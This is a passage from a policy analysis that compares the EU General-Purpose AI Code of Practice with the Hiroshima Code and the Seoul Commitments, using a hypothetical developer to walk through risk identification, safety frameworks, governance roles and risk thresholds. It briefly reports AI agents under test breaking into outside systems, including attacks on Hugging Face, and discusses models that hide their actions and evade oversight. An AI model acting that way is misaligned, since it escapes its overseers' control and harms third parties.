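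2. It analyses the characteristics of each risk. Three are essential and come from the AI Act's definition of systemic risk: the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the products built on the model. Six others merely contribute, such as speed, irreversibility and growth with the number of users.
3. It looks for the sources of each risk. The drafters list 37 possible ones: 14 capabilities, 10 propensities (tendencies such as bias or "hallucination") and 13 circumstances, including how much human oversight the model has and how many people use it.
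4. It selects the risks that are systemic. The four specified risks join the list automatically.
5. It develops scenarios for every risk on the final list, describing how the risk might become real.

The requirements for the last step, developing risk scenarios, were stricter in an earlier draft. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, March 2025) required at least one scenario for each risk, and each scenario had to include the sources of the risk and the path from the model to the harm. In the final text, the number and detail of scenarios need only be "appropriate". A signatory could still hardly justify having none, since it commits to developing scenarios for each identified risk and later bases its risk modelling on them.

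A developer could still benefit from writing vague scenarios. A later model can count as similarly safe, and so avoid some duties, only if the developer foresees no materially different scenario for it. That is easier to claim when the original scenarios are less specific.

The Hiroshima Code has no comparable sequence, since the G7 expects organisations to find risks largely through testing. Under paragraph I of the Seoul Commitments, companies should consider a model's capabilities, its context, its safeguards and its foreseeable use and misuse. These are sensible inputs, but the companies did not agree on a method for using them to produce a list of risks.

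### Discrimination in the invented model

Suppose recruitment firms want to build the hypothetical developer's model into software that ranks job applicants and rejects those ranked lowest without a human check. In a trial, the developer finds that the model marks down applicants with career breaks, which would put many mothers at a disadvantage.

Under the EU Code, the developer puts discrimination in recruitment on its first list of risks, because non-discrimination is among the examples it must draw on. It reads the research on automated hiring and perhaps interviews job-seekers. It cannot dismiss the risk just because few recruiters use such tools today, since signatories recognise in recital (g) that they should extrapolate current rates of adoption.

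Two of the essential characteristics look easy to establish if many firms adopt the software, because one model's bias would then affect applicants across the EU. It is harder to establish that the risk is *specific* to high-impact capabilities. Much weaker models can also rank CVs in a biased way, which suggests that it is not. However, firms may be willing to remove the human check only because the new model is so capable, in which case the harm depends on the same capabilities that put the model in the systemic-risk category. A careful developer would probably select the risk, but the text does not clearly require it to.

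If a developer identifies discrimination as a risk, it might write a scenario in which 40 recruitment services rely on its model and all reject the same applicants. Each service sees only its own rejections, so nobody notices the pattern for a year. The sources of the risk would be the model's bias, the number of business users and the lack of human oversight. The developer would then estimate the risk and set criteria for judging whether it is acceptable.

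The three texts would leave quite different records of this work:

- Under Hiroshima action 1 the developer should document its testing measures, and under action 3 it should publish a transparency report for each significant new release. The G7's suggested contents include an assessment of harmful bias, discrimination and effects on fairness, so an applicant or a journalist might learn about the career-break problem.
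- Under the Seoul Commitments, a developer that does not regard discrimination as severe can leave it out of its safety framework. Readers of the framework could not tell whether the company had considered the risk and rejected it or had never thought of it.
- Under Measure 7.3 of the EU Code, the Model Report must describe how the developer searched for risks of the five types and what it assumed about the use of the model in other products. For each systemic risk it must give an estimate and a justification. The drafters did not expressly require a reason for every rejected risk, although a description that passed over a known bias would invite questions from the AI Office.

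### From six fixed risks to four

Three drafts preceded the final EU Code, in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, according to the law firm Freshfields' *The Final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The first contained six risks. In the list given by another law firm, DLA Piper, four are early versions of the risks in the final Code, including one called "persuasion and manipulation". The other two were large-scale discrimination and the use of models to automate AI research. According to a summary on the legal site Mondaq, persuasion and manipulation still included large-scale disinformation and loss of trust in the media at that stage. The digital-rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, or CDT (2024), complained that bias came last and that the drafters treated it "quite narrowly".

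The second draft reduced the list to five risks by folding automated AI research into "loss of human oversight". It kept "large-scale, illegal discrimination" and put privacy among the additional risks that signatories would consider. The drafters said they had considered, among other things, whether major international frameworks recognised a risk, and the first framework they cited was the Hiroshima Code. By that standard, discrimination had a stronger case for inclusion than loss of control, which the G7 names only in part.

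In the third draft, the drafters nevertheless moved discrimination from the fixed list to an appendix of "other types of risks for potential consideration", which also listed privacy. They also dropped international recognition from their stated considerations. A signatory had to select a risk from the appendix only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. The drafters described the removed risks as serious but thought that other rules addressed them better. They cited the AI Act's chapters on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act for online platforms and the Digital Markets Act for the largest digital companies.

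On 25 March 2025, lawmakers who had negotiated the AI Act protested to the Commission that the draft code presented mandatory duties, including tests for wide-scale discrimination and the spread of disinformation, as "entirely voluntary" (Fortune, 2025).

In the final text of July 2025, the drafters kept the same four risks but replaced the optional appendix with the five types and the search described above. They added examples such as public mental health and concentration of power, and rewrote the description of harmful manipulation. The third draft's version covered decisions that people would not otherwise have taken, and included large-scale fraud. The final version covers beliefs as well as behaviour and no longer mentions fraud. Brando Benifei, one of the protesting lawmakers, and his colleague Michael McNamara welcomed the result as a "compromise", according to Agence Europe's *MEPs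 Benifei and McNamara welcome "first level of protection"*.

### Which risks count as systemic

The case for a short list is mainly legal. The chairs and vice-chairs argue, in a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, that the core of the AI Act's definition is a risk "specific to" capabilities at or beyond the level of the most advanced models. They want the Commission to state clearly that the duties apply only to risks specific to frontier capabilities. On this view, a harm that an ordinary model can cause just as well is a matter for other laws, however serious.

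CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) sets out the opposing case in most detail. CDT reads the Act as applying the capability test to the model. CDT argues that once a model passes, the provider should assess every large-scale risk, because a model used in thousands of products magnifies old harms as well as new ones. It also cites recital 110 of the Act, which mentions discrimination and privacy.

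The wording of Article 3(65) supports the drafters' reading, because the phrase "specific to the high-impact capabilities" describes the risk, not the model. A recital can guide the reading of an article but cannot override it. CDT has a stronger argument when it accepts the test and argues that discrimination can meet it. It cites research in which larger models understood African-American English better but showed more prejudice against people who use it. If bias can grow with capability, a developer cannot assume that discrimination is a problem only in weak models.

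CDT's reply to the argument about other laws is also persuasive:

- The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and many model providers run neither.
- The Digital Markets Act contains no assessment of fundamental rights.
- The GDPR may not apply to a model that counts as anonymous, which has to be decided case by case.
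- The AI Act's rules on high-risk systems require a system's provider to manage only those risks that it can reasonably reduce through the system's own design or through technical information.

The last gap directly affects the hypothetical developer's customers. A recruitment firm may be unable to correct a bias in a model it did not build. Its own duties as provider of a high-risk system will not start before December 2027, at least nine months after the model's launch. In a joint letter published by CDT (2025), civil society groups added that model providers could refuse to tell such customers about optional risks the providers had not selected.

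Hugging Face, which hosts openly shared AI models, criticised the list on different grounds. Its *EU AI Act* (2024) argued that the first draft largely missed unintentional harm from immature products in wide use, such as a global outage caused by faulty AI-written code. Its *EU AI Act* (2025), a response to the third draft, accepted only cyber offence as concrete enough to measure. The company cited a study that had found no immediate biological risk from current models, saw no convincing evidence that better models drive misinformation, and called loss of control "closer to a science-fiction scenario". It feared that small developers could not show diligence on risks for which no agreed methods existed.

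The point about methods was fair and still partly applies to manipulation. The judgement on loss of control looks less sound now, because AI agents under test at several companies got into outside systems in 2026. Hugging Face's example of a global outage fits within the final Code, which requires signatories to draw on examples that include risks to critical sectors and infrastructure.

*GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), by ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that took part in the drafting, praises the final text for no longer treating fundamental rights as secondary. Rights now have the same standing as health or security in the search for risks, but the praise is less true of the outcome, because discrimination must pass a test of specificity that the four specified risks skip. Two signatories with very similar models could apply that test in good faith and reach opposite conclusions about the same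 bias. The AI Office would be the first to notice the difference, because it receives both Model Reports.

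## Writing a safety framework and assigning responsibility

Once a developer has a list of risks, it needs rules for dealing with them and people responsible for applying those rules. All three texts call for written rules. Under Hiroshima action 5, organisations should develop, implement and disclose policies on AI governance and risk management. The Seoul companies promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. Signatories of the EU Code commit to a "state-of-the-art Safety and Security Framework", and the Code prescribes its contents.

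### What the document has to contain

Action 5 is the broadest duty and the least specific. It covers risks of every size and includes privacy policies, but the G7 set no format or deadline, so a few separate policies on a company's website could satisfy it. The Seoul framework only has to cover severe risks. Its contents follow from the numbered paragraphs: how the company assesses risks, which thresholds it sets, what safeguards it will use, what it does when a risk reaches a threshold, who is responsible and how outsiders are involved.

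The EU list, in Measure 1.1, is longer and more exact. The table shows which of its items would also meet the requirements of the other two texts if the developer publishes them. This condition matters because developers send the EU framework to the AI Office, and the public may see only a summary or nothing.

| Required in the EU framework | Would it also meet Seoul? | Would it also meet Hiroshima action 5? |
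|---|---|---|
| Overview of current and planned measures for assessing and reducing systemic risk | Yes (I, III) | Yes |
| Trigger points for lighter evaluations, with reasons | Goes further: companies assess risks throughout a model's life but need not set trigger points (I) | No matching duty |
| Risk tiers or other criteria for acceptable risk, with reasons | Largely, if the company adds examples of intolerable situations (II) | No matching duty, though the OECD questionnaire covers thresholds |
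| Safeguards needed at each risk tier | Yes (III) | Partly: mitigation measures, but no tiers |
| Forecast of when a model will pass the highest tier reached so far | No matching duty | No matching duty |
| Whether and how outsiders, such as governments, influence the decision to proceed | Partly: VIII also covers outside input on the framework's adequacy and the company's adherence | No matching duty |
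| Who is responsible for which part of risk management | Yes (VI) | Yes |
| How the company updates the framework and approves a new version | Partly: companies explain changes publicly | Partly: organisations should update their policies regularly |

Trigger points are moments between full assessments when a developer runs a quick check on a model. Samwald and colleagues suggest defining them by time, training compute, stage of development or number of users, among other things. The invented developer could run automated tests after every 10^25 training operations, so a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would get three checks. It could add a fourth before giving all its staff access to the model. These checks need not meet the EU Code's full testing standards, but a worrying result should lead to a deeper assessment.

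The forecast is the least familiar item. If a developer has defined four tiers of cyber capability and its existing models have reached the second, it must estimate when it will have a model above that tier, for example a 30% chance by the end of 2027 and 70% by the end of 2028. It must also give its assumptions and uncertainties, and it may use surveys or estimates produced jointly with other companies. The forecast would give the AI Office early warning and help the developer judge whether its safeguards are likely to be ready in time.

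Google DeepMind's public framework has a similar measure. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded comparison of nine AI companies, reports that Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical capability levels to warn that a model may reach one before the next assessment. But an alert goes off only when a model is already close to a critical level, whereas the EU requires a forecast from the start.

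Under the EU Code, the framework as a whole must be state of the art, so covering every row of the table would not be enough. A developer may therefore have to revise its framework when a competitor finds a clearly better way to manage a risk, even if its own models have not changed. The Seoul companies promised only to take emerging best practice into account. A developer that publishes its EU framework would need to add little for Seoul, mainly the examples of intolerable situations and a fuller account of outside involvement. For Hiroshima it would also need to add its privacy policies and a way of handling risks too small to count as systemic.

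### Deadlines for the invented developer

The Seoul deadline for publishing a safety framework passed in February 2025, so the hypothetical developer should already have a public one. The Hiroshima Code sets no deadline. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments did not promise a new framework for each model.

Under the EU Code, two limits apply together. A signatory must have confirmed its framework no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission of the model, and no later than two weeks before placing the model on the market. "Confirmed" means that the framework has received the approvals required by the company's own governance procedures. If the developer notifies the Commission on Monday 11 January 2027, the dates are:

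| Date | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| 11 January 2027 | The developer notifies the Commission |
| 8 February 2027 | Last day to confirm the framework (four weeks after notification) |
| 15 February 2027 | Last day to give the AI Office access, if the developer confirmed the framework on 8 February |
| 1 March 2027 | The model goes on the EU market |
| 1 March 2028 | Latest date for the first yearly assessment |

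The two-week limit also falls on 15 February, but it has no effect here because the four-week limit comes first. The two-week limit would come first only if the developer notified the Commission after 18 January, less than six weeks before launch.

The AI Office must have unredacted access to the framework within five business days of its confirmation. The period starts on the day the framework is actually confirmed, even if that is before the deadline for confirming it. If the board confirms the framework on Wednesday 20 January, access is due by Wednesday 27 January.

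However, the developer's January 2027 notification is late if it knew in the spring of 2026 that its training run would pass the EU threshold. A notification on 1 June 2026 would have required a confirmed framework by 29 June, eight months before launch and possibly before training had finished. Under the Code, the four weeks run from the actual notification, so a company that notifies late gains time to write its framework but risks a fine under the AI Act.

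A developer with a confirmed framework for an earlier model can reuse it for a new model, but has to check that the framework suits the new model and update it where necessary.

### Updates and the yearly assessment

Signatories to the EU code must assess their framework every 12 months from the date they place the model on the market, or sooner if they have reasonable grounds to think it no longer works or that they are not following it. Such grounds include a planned change in how the signatory develops models, safeguards that are becoming less effective, and a serious incident or near miss. An incident at another company can count if it involved a similar model and indicates that the signatory's own risks may be unacceptable.

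The assessment covers adequacy and adherence. Adequacy is whether the framework suits the company's models as they are now and as it expects to develop and use them over the next 12 months. For adherence, the company must list every instance since the last assessment in which it did not follow its framework, with the reasons. If a departure could happen again, the company must also make a plan to prevent it.

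Suppose the developer skips the check planned at 2 × 10^25 operations because the testing team is busy with another model. Even if nothing goes wrong and the next check finds no new danger, the developer has to record the missed check and its cause in the next assessment. If the team remains understaffed, the developer also needs a remediation plan, which could include hiring more testers or moving the trigger point.

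Neither the Seoul Commitments nor the Hiroshima Code contains such a duty. Under Seoul paragraph VI, companies promise to adhere to their commitments and to review their accountability arrangements continuously. Under paragraph VII, they also promise to be publicly transparent about implementation. A company acting in that spirit would disclose a missed test, but the text does not mention departures. Action 5 of the Hiroshima Code has no rule on recording departures.

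*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, a public document on a model's properties and test results, although it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. Under the EU Code, a company that did this would have to record the lapse and explain it.

The AI Office might not see that explanation, though. Signatories promise to send it the framework and any updates, but the Code doesn't expressly require them to send the assessment. The AI Office would probably have to request it, relying on the signatories' duty to keep track of their processes and key decisions.

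The EU and Seoul texts both call for companies to explain updates, but to different readers. With each update, an EU signatory includes a changelog with a version number, a date, and an explanation of how and why the framework changed. The Seoul companies promised to tell the public when their approaches change and why. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification, and that outsiders could not easily tell a reasonable adjustment from a retreat. For instance, xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds that were missing from the final version of August 2025. A changelog would at least have required the company to give a reason.

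### Who is responsible for the risk

The only duty on responsibility in the Seoul Commitments is to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources". Under Hiroshima action 5, organisations should have internal mechanisms for governing risk and train their staff in them. Either text would let a company make its head of research responsible for everything, including deciding whether the research is too dangerous to continue.

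Commitment 8 of the EU Code is designed to separate these roles. Under Measure 8.1, signatories define four responsibilities and allocate them across the company, from the board to the operational teams. They can presume they have met this measure if they follow a model arrangement in a way that suits their risks. The last column applies this arrangement to the invented developer.

| Responsibility | The work | Who holds it in the model arrangement | Invented developer |
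|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervise how the company manages systemic risk | A board committee or a suitable independent body | The board's risk committee |
| Ownership | Manage the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run the activities that create the risk | The heads of research and product |
| Support and monitoring | Conduct risk assessments, and help and check the risk owners | At least one executive who does not run those activities | The chief risk officer |
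| Assurance | Tell the board whether the measures are adequate | A suitable person or committee, backed by internal audit and, where appropriate, outside reviewers | The head of internal audit |

Under the model arrangement, the head of research can own the risks but cannot also be the executive who monitors them. A respected safety researcher could take charge of monitoring only if that person were also a top executive. This arrangement is only one way to comply, so the developer could choose another structure if it showed that all four responsibilities were clearly defined and suitably allocated. Small and medium-sized companies can use simpler versions, for example by giving oversight mainly to one board member instead of a committee.

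The texts also differ on resources. Seoul paragraph VI requires "sufficient" resources but lets the company decide what that means. Hiroshima's Action 5 does not mention them. Measure 8.2 of the EU Code lists staff, money, access to information and computing power, and requires the company's management bodies to oversee how these are allocated. Computing power is unusual in a corporate governance rule, but a risk team needs it to run its own tests on a large model. If the invented developer gives its chief risk officer 30 people but makes them wait behind the product teams for chips, it may satisfy its own definition of sufficient resources under Seoul but fall short of Measure 8.2.

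On 28 October 2026, DG CNECT, the Commission's directorate-general for digital policy, published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a study of how to interpret these rules. It concentrates on Measure 8.1 because "the need for clarification is greatest here". The study starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, then considers the surrounding law and the purpose of each measure. It also draws on the EU law principles of proportionality and *effet utile*, under which a rule should be read so that it has a practical effect. It then compares the measures with practice in other safety-critical industries and uses the results to draw up priorities for providers, with a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

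The invented developer would be wise to work through that checklist before it confirms its framework in February. The report's legal weight is less clear. Signatories accept that the safety chapter must be read in accordance with AI Office guidance on the AI Act, but a report from the directorate is not necessarily such guidance. In any case, the principle of *effet utile* would count against an arrangement that exists only on paper, such as a chief risk officer whom the head of research can dismiss.

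Few companies had documented such a structure when Stelling and colleagues scored their public frameworks. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, while Cohere, G42 and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail. Seven of the 12 companies scored 0% on internal audit. The researchers graded only what the frameworks contained, so a company may have an audit team that it didn't mention. A signatory to the EU Code, by contrast, must describe in its framework who is responsible for what.

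In 2026, the Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews risks. The Institute also could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives. Neither point proves a breach of Commitment 8, which does not require the monitoring executive to have a veto.

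### Which Seoul companies published a framework

Some of the Seoul companies had frameworks well before the February 2025 deadline. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul commitments, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had theirs by August 2024. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the research group METR, counts 12 published frameworks as of March 2025, a month after the deadline, though xAI's was still a draft.

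The list still had the same 12 companies when METR updated this analysis nine months later, in December 2025, though xAI had replaced its draft with a final version. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running index, gives the position of the remaining eight companies.

| Position in December 2025 | Seoul companies |
|---|---|
| Published a safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI, xAI |
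| Published a related document | IBM (a summary of its existing AI governance), Samsung Electronics (a framework for AI that runs on its devices) |
| Published no framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai |

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), companies announced more than half of the frameworks in 2025. METR had listed all 12 by March, so most of these must have appeared in the first three months of 2025, around the summit. The deadline therefore seems to have prompted willing companies to publish, but to have had little effect on the rest once it passed.

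Sources disagree about how many companies broke the promise, mainly because they apply different tests. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) puts the number at eight of 20, apparently counting IBM and Samsung. It also notes that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, applied a stricter test a few days after the summit and found that most of the original 16 companies had failed to meet "every component" of the promise. Its examples included Meta, which does have a framework. The stricter test is closer to the Seoul text, because the companies promised a framework that shows how they meet the commitments, and a document without thresholds, for example, does not show this.

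The Future of Life Institute recorded that two of the six companies without a framework, Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai), had still not published one by June 2026. Mistral has also signed the EU Code, which requires it to give the AI Office a framework if it has a model with systemic risk, even if that framework is not public. Mistral's failure to publish a framework therefore breaks its Seoul commitment but does not show whether it complies with the EU Code.

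### How far existing frameworks go towards the EU Code

A company that had published a Seoul framework might hope to reuse it for the EU Code. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched public documents from over a dozen companies, including frameworks and model cards, for passages relevant to each safety and security measure in the Code's third draft. For most measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies.

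This is good evidence that the drafters did not invent most of the measures, but weaker evidence that companies were ready to comply, because a relevant passage may cover only part of a measure and five companies may be fewer than half of those studied. The researchers said that the comparison did not indicate legal compliance. They also used the draft's 16 commitments, which the drafters later reduced to ten.

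The Georgetown research centre CSET (2025) concluded that the safety chapter "goes far beyond current industry practices". This can be consistent with individual measures having several precedents, because there may be no company that carries out all of them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues found a similar pattern when they graded the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. But a company that matched the best framework on every criterion would have scored 54%.

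The gap was widest in governance, where the median was 20% and the best combination of existing practices would have reached 75%. The four EU responsibilities may therefore be one of the easier parts of the Code to implement, since companies can borrow them from one another or from older industries. The percentages do not measure compliance with the Code, because the criteria only resemble some of its provisions and companies scored points for making a commitment, regardless of its quality. The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, also helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

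METR's December count is more favorable. All 12 frameworks contained something on accountability and on updates, and nine covered when or how often the company evaluates its models. But METR counted a framework if it expressed an intention to set up oversight, while SaferAI's scores depended on the detail. SaferAI's approach is the better guide for the invented developer, because the AI Office will want to know who holds each responsibility.

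The Future of Life Institute, which collected its evidence up to 3 June 2026, lists new versions of the Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta frameworks from that spring. OpenAI's framework was still the April 2025 version, which predates the EU Code, and xAI's dated from August 2025. The institute's reviewers graded the frameworks from B- for Anthropic to D for xAI, and found that they sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or clear decision-making authority. The institute recorded Anthropic and Meta as having substantially implemented their frameworks, and Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI as still implementing theirs. At least for Anthropic, that status came from the company's own survey response.

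At the end of July 2026, two days before the Commission gained its enforcement powers, OpenAI outlined how its safety, security and transparency work aligns with the EU Code, according to *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026).

Anthropic counts its Responsible Scaling Policy as its framework under the Seoul commitments and has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the EU AI Act and SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. According to the Future of Life Institute, the compliance framework covers harms such as more than 50 deaths in one incident or a billion dollars of damage, while the older scaling policy concentrates on threats as extreme as human extinction. A cyber-attack that killed 60 people would fall under the compliance framework but probably not under the scaling policy.

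Separate documents could suit the invented developer if it wants to revise its public policy often. METR's *Published company policies* lists five versions of Anthropic's policy, from 3.0 in February 2026 to 3.4. If the developer used one document as both its public policy and its EU framework, each revision would need an EU changelog and would have to reach the AI Office within five business days of approval. With two documents, the developer must keep its public policy consistent with what it has told the AI Office, and its staff must know which document applies to each decision.

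## Setting risk thresholds and deciding whether to proceed

The three texts differ most on how developers should decide whether a model is too dangerous to train further or release. The Hiroshima Code calls some risks unacceptable but gives no way to measure them. Companies that signed the Seoul Commitments promised to set risk thresholds and, in extreme cases, not to develop or deploy a model at all. The EU Code requires its signatories to define measurable risk tiers, allow a safety margin, and proceed only if they can justify the remaining risk.

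### What counts as too much risk

In a single sentence of the Hiroshima Code's preamble, the G7 says organisations should not develop or deploy advanced AI that weakens democracy, does particular harm to people or communities, helps terrorists, encourages criminal use or poses "substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". Under action 1, testing and mitigation should also seek to ensure that systems do not pose "unreasonable risks". The G7 does not define "substantial" or "unreasonable". A model that finds software flaws might pose a substantial but reasonable risk because it helps defenders more than attackers, and an organisation could not tell from the Code whether to release it.

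Action 3 of the Hiroshima Code comes closest to setting a decision point. It suggests that transparency reports include red-teaming results on a model's "fitness for moving beyond the development stage". Somebody must therefore judge that fitness, but the G7 set no criteria for doing so.

Under paragraph II of the Seoul text held by AGORA, companies set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They also assess whether a model has breached a threshold and monitor how close it is to doing so. They may define thresholds by capabilities, estimated risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model, as long as they can assess whether a breach has happened. Under paragraph IV, they develop and deploy a model further only if they assess that the remaining risk would stay below the thresholds. If no mitigation can achieve that, they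 promise not to develop or deploy it at all.

These paragraphs are hard to reconcile when a company defines its threshold by capability. A filter that blocks requests for hacking help reduces the risk from a model but leaves its capability unchanged, so no filter could bring the model below the threshold. Taken literally, paragraph IV would then rule out release. In practice, a company can treat the threshold as the point where stronger safeguards become compulsory, and then judge whether those safeguards are good enough.

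Under its *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" level until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. At the "Critical" level it also requires safeguards during development, even if it has no plans to release the model. OpenAI (2025) presented the framework as part of its progress on the Seoul commitments. The approach fits their phrase "unless adequately mitigated", but the final decision depends more on a judgement about safeguards than on a measured capability.

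Samwald and colleagues wrote a more detailed procedure into Commitment 4 of the EU Code. For each systemic risk it has identified, a signatory:

1. defines measurable risk tiers based at least on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached;
2. explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and why this ensures that it is;
3. applies them to the model with a safety margin;
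4. proceeds only if each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.

If tiers do not suit a risk, a signatory may use other criteria instead, except for the four specified risks, which include cyber offence and loss of control.

The framework lists the safeguards needed at each tier, and a signatory may release even a very capable model if those safeguards make the risk acceptable. The test of overall risk matters when a model falls slightly short of two limits at once. For example, a model just below the limits for hacking and for hiding its actions could be more dangerous than either result suggests, because it can do both fairly well.

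### Who sets the limit and who can question it

The developer sets the limit under all three texts. They differ in what it has to explain and to whom.

| | Hiroshima Code | Seoul Commitments | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the limit | "Substantial" or "unreasonable" risk, undefined | Thresholds for severe risks | Measurable tiers, or other criteria for some risks |
| Allowance for error | None specified | None specified, though companies monitor how close a model is | Safety margin |
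| Outside input on the limit | None specified | Expected from trusted actors, including home governments "as appropriate" | Optional, but the developer describes any outside influence on its decision |
| Audience for the reasons | None specified | The public, with exceptions for sensitive information | The AI Office |
| If the risk is too high | Should not develop or deploy | No development or deployment if mitigations cannot keep the risk below the threshold | No proceeding until the risk is acceptable |

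Government input could be a real check under the Seoul commitments, but a company can decide that it is not appropriate. The companies also said that their thresholds should align with relevant international agreements. The day after the companies made their commitments, 27 countries and the EU agreed to develop shared thresholds of their own. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* quotes Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, as saying that companies would set the thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, while countries would work out where risks become severe. The countries named meaningfully helping non-state actors to obtain or use chemical or biological weapons and evading human oversight as capabilities that could pose severe risks, but gave no measure for either. China took part in the summit but did not sign that agreement,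 although Zhipu.ai, one of the original companies to make the Seoul commitments, is Chinese.

The invented developer, whose home government is the United States, could therefore choose its Seoul thresholds with little outside help and keep its promise, provided it explains publicly how it chose them and gives examples of situations in which the risk would be intolerable.

Under the EU Code, the developer has to persuade a regulator that a model's risks are acceptable. Its framework must explain why it chose its risk tiers. The Model Report must then justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable, give the safety margins, and describe how the developer decided whether to proceed. The developer must also list the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold.

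The AI Office does not approve the model before launch. The developer must give the AI Office its reasons by the launch on 1 March 2027, even if it is allowed to deliver the rest of the report later. In principle, the AI Office could first read them on the day customers start using the model. If it then found the limit too lax, it would have to use its powers under the AI Act.

### A score just under the limit

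Suppose the developer has defined three tiers of cyber capability. A model reaches the third tier if, without human help, it completes at least 60% of a set of simulated attacks on well-defended networks. The developer's framework allows general release of second-tier models but restricts third-tier models to vetted security firms until stronger safeguards are in place. In January 2027 the new model scores 56%.

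If 60% is also the company's Seoul threshold, the model has not crossed it. The company has to notice that the model is close, but the Seoul text requires nothing further, so it may go ahead with the general release. The text also allows the company to treat anything above 50% as a breach. Under the Hiroshima Code, the score has no fixed significance, because the developer only has to avoid a "substantial" risk.

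Under the EU Code, the developer must add a safety margin before it compares the score with the tier. The margin must account for the possibility that the model becomes more capable after the test, that the test underestimated it, and that safeguards fail. Suppose that with the company's earlier models, outside testers using better tools scored five percentage points higher on average than its own staff, and customers' software then added another three points within six months. Adding both allowances gives 56 + 5 + 3 = 64%, so the developer should treat the model as having reached the third tier. It then has to limit access on 1 March or have the stronger safeguards ready by then.

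If the developer can show that its staff used the best available tools this time, the first allowance disappears and the estimate falls to 59%, just inside the second tier. The result would still be hard to defend if the test was small. With 100 independent tasks, the standard error of a 56% score is √(0.56 × 0.44 / 100), or about five percentage points, so chance alone could explain the original gap of four points. The Code doesn't specify the size of the margin, but it requires the margin to be "appropriate", so a developer that picks three points because four would delay the launch is breaking the Code.

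Signatories must also act before proceeding if they can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon stop being acceptable. Even a convincing 59% might therefore not be enough for a March launch if the developer plans to give the model new hacking tools in April that would take it past 60%. The developer would need to deal with the problem before the launch.

If a model reached the third tier, the developer would also have to define a fourth and add it to its framework, because at least one tier must remain unreached. Otherwise, the developer would have no measurable limit left for its next, more capable model.

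OpenAI's public documents suggest that this can happen. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of its EU framework, has three cyber tiers. A model is in the highest tier if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the Critical cyber level of the Preparedness Framework, which it described in very similar terms. If Astra is also in the highest tier of the EU summary, OpenAI needs a fourth tier to meet Measure 4.1, unless its full framework already contains one.

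The same summary has a more obvious gap on harmful manipulation, for which it gives no tiers. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. That may well be true, but manipulation is one of the four specified risks, so a signatory must still define measurable tiers for it. Perhaps the version sent to the AI Office has them.

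The summary is closer to the Code on safety margins. OpenAI treats a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, and it has sometimes assumed that a model crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. It applied this margin to Astra in August 2026, changing its conduct weeks before it had firmer evidence. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI expanded its testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements.

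### Stopping during training and after release

The Seoul commitments and the EU code both apply to development as well as release. This matters because a model could be stolen or get out of its test environment before the company releases it. A model can therefore be too risky to train even if the company does not intend to sell it.

The simplest way to stop is to interrupt the training run and save the model, but the company must still protect the saved weights. It may also have to run the model to find out whether a new safeguard works. Under Measure 4.2 of the EU Code, a developer that finds a risk unacceptable must add mitigations and repeat the whole risk assessment before proceeding. "Proceeding with the development" therefore cannot sensibly include every safety test, or a developer that had stopped could never collect the evidence it needed to restart. The drafters did not specify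 which work may continue during a stop.

OpenAI had to decide for itself what work to pause in summer 2026, after AI agents it was testing attacked the model-sharing company Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for work that could run code or reach the internet, then let individual projects resume once they were safe enough. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run remained on hold while smaller ones went ahead. The company gave safety and alignment projects priority in moving to more secure systems.

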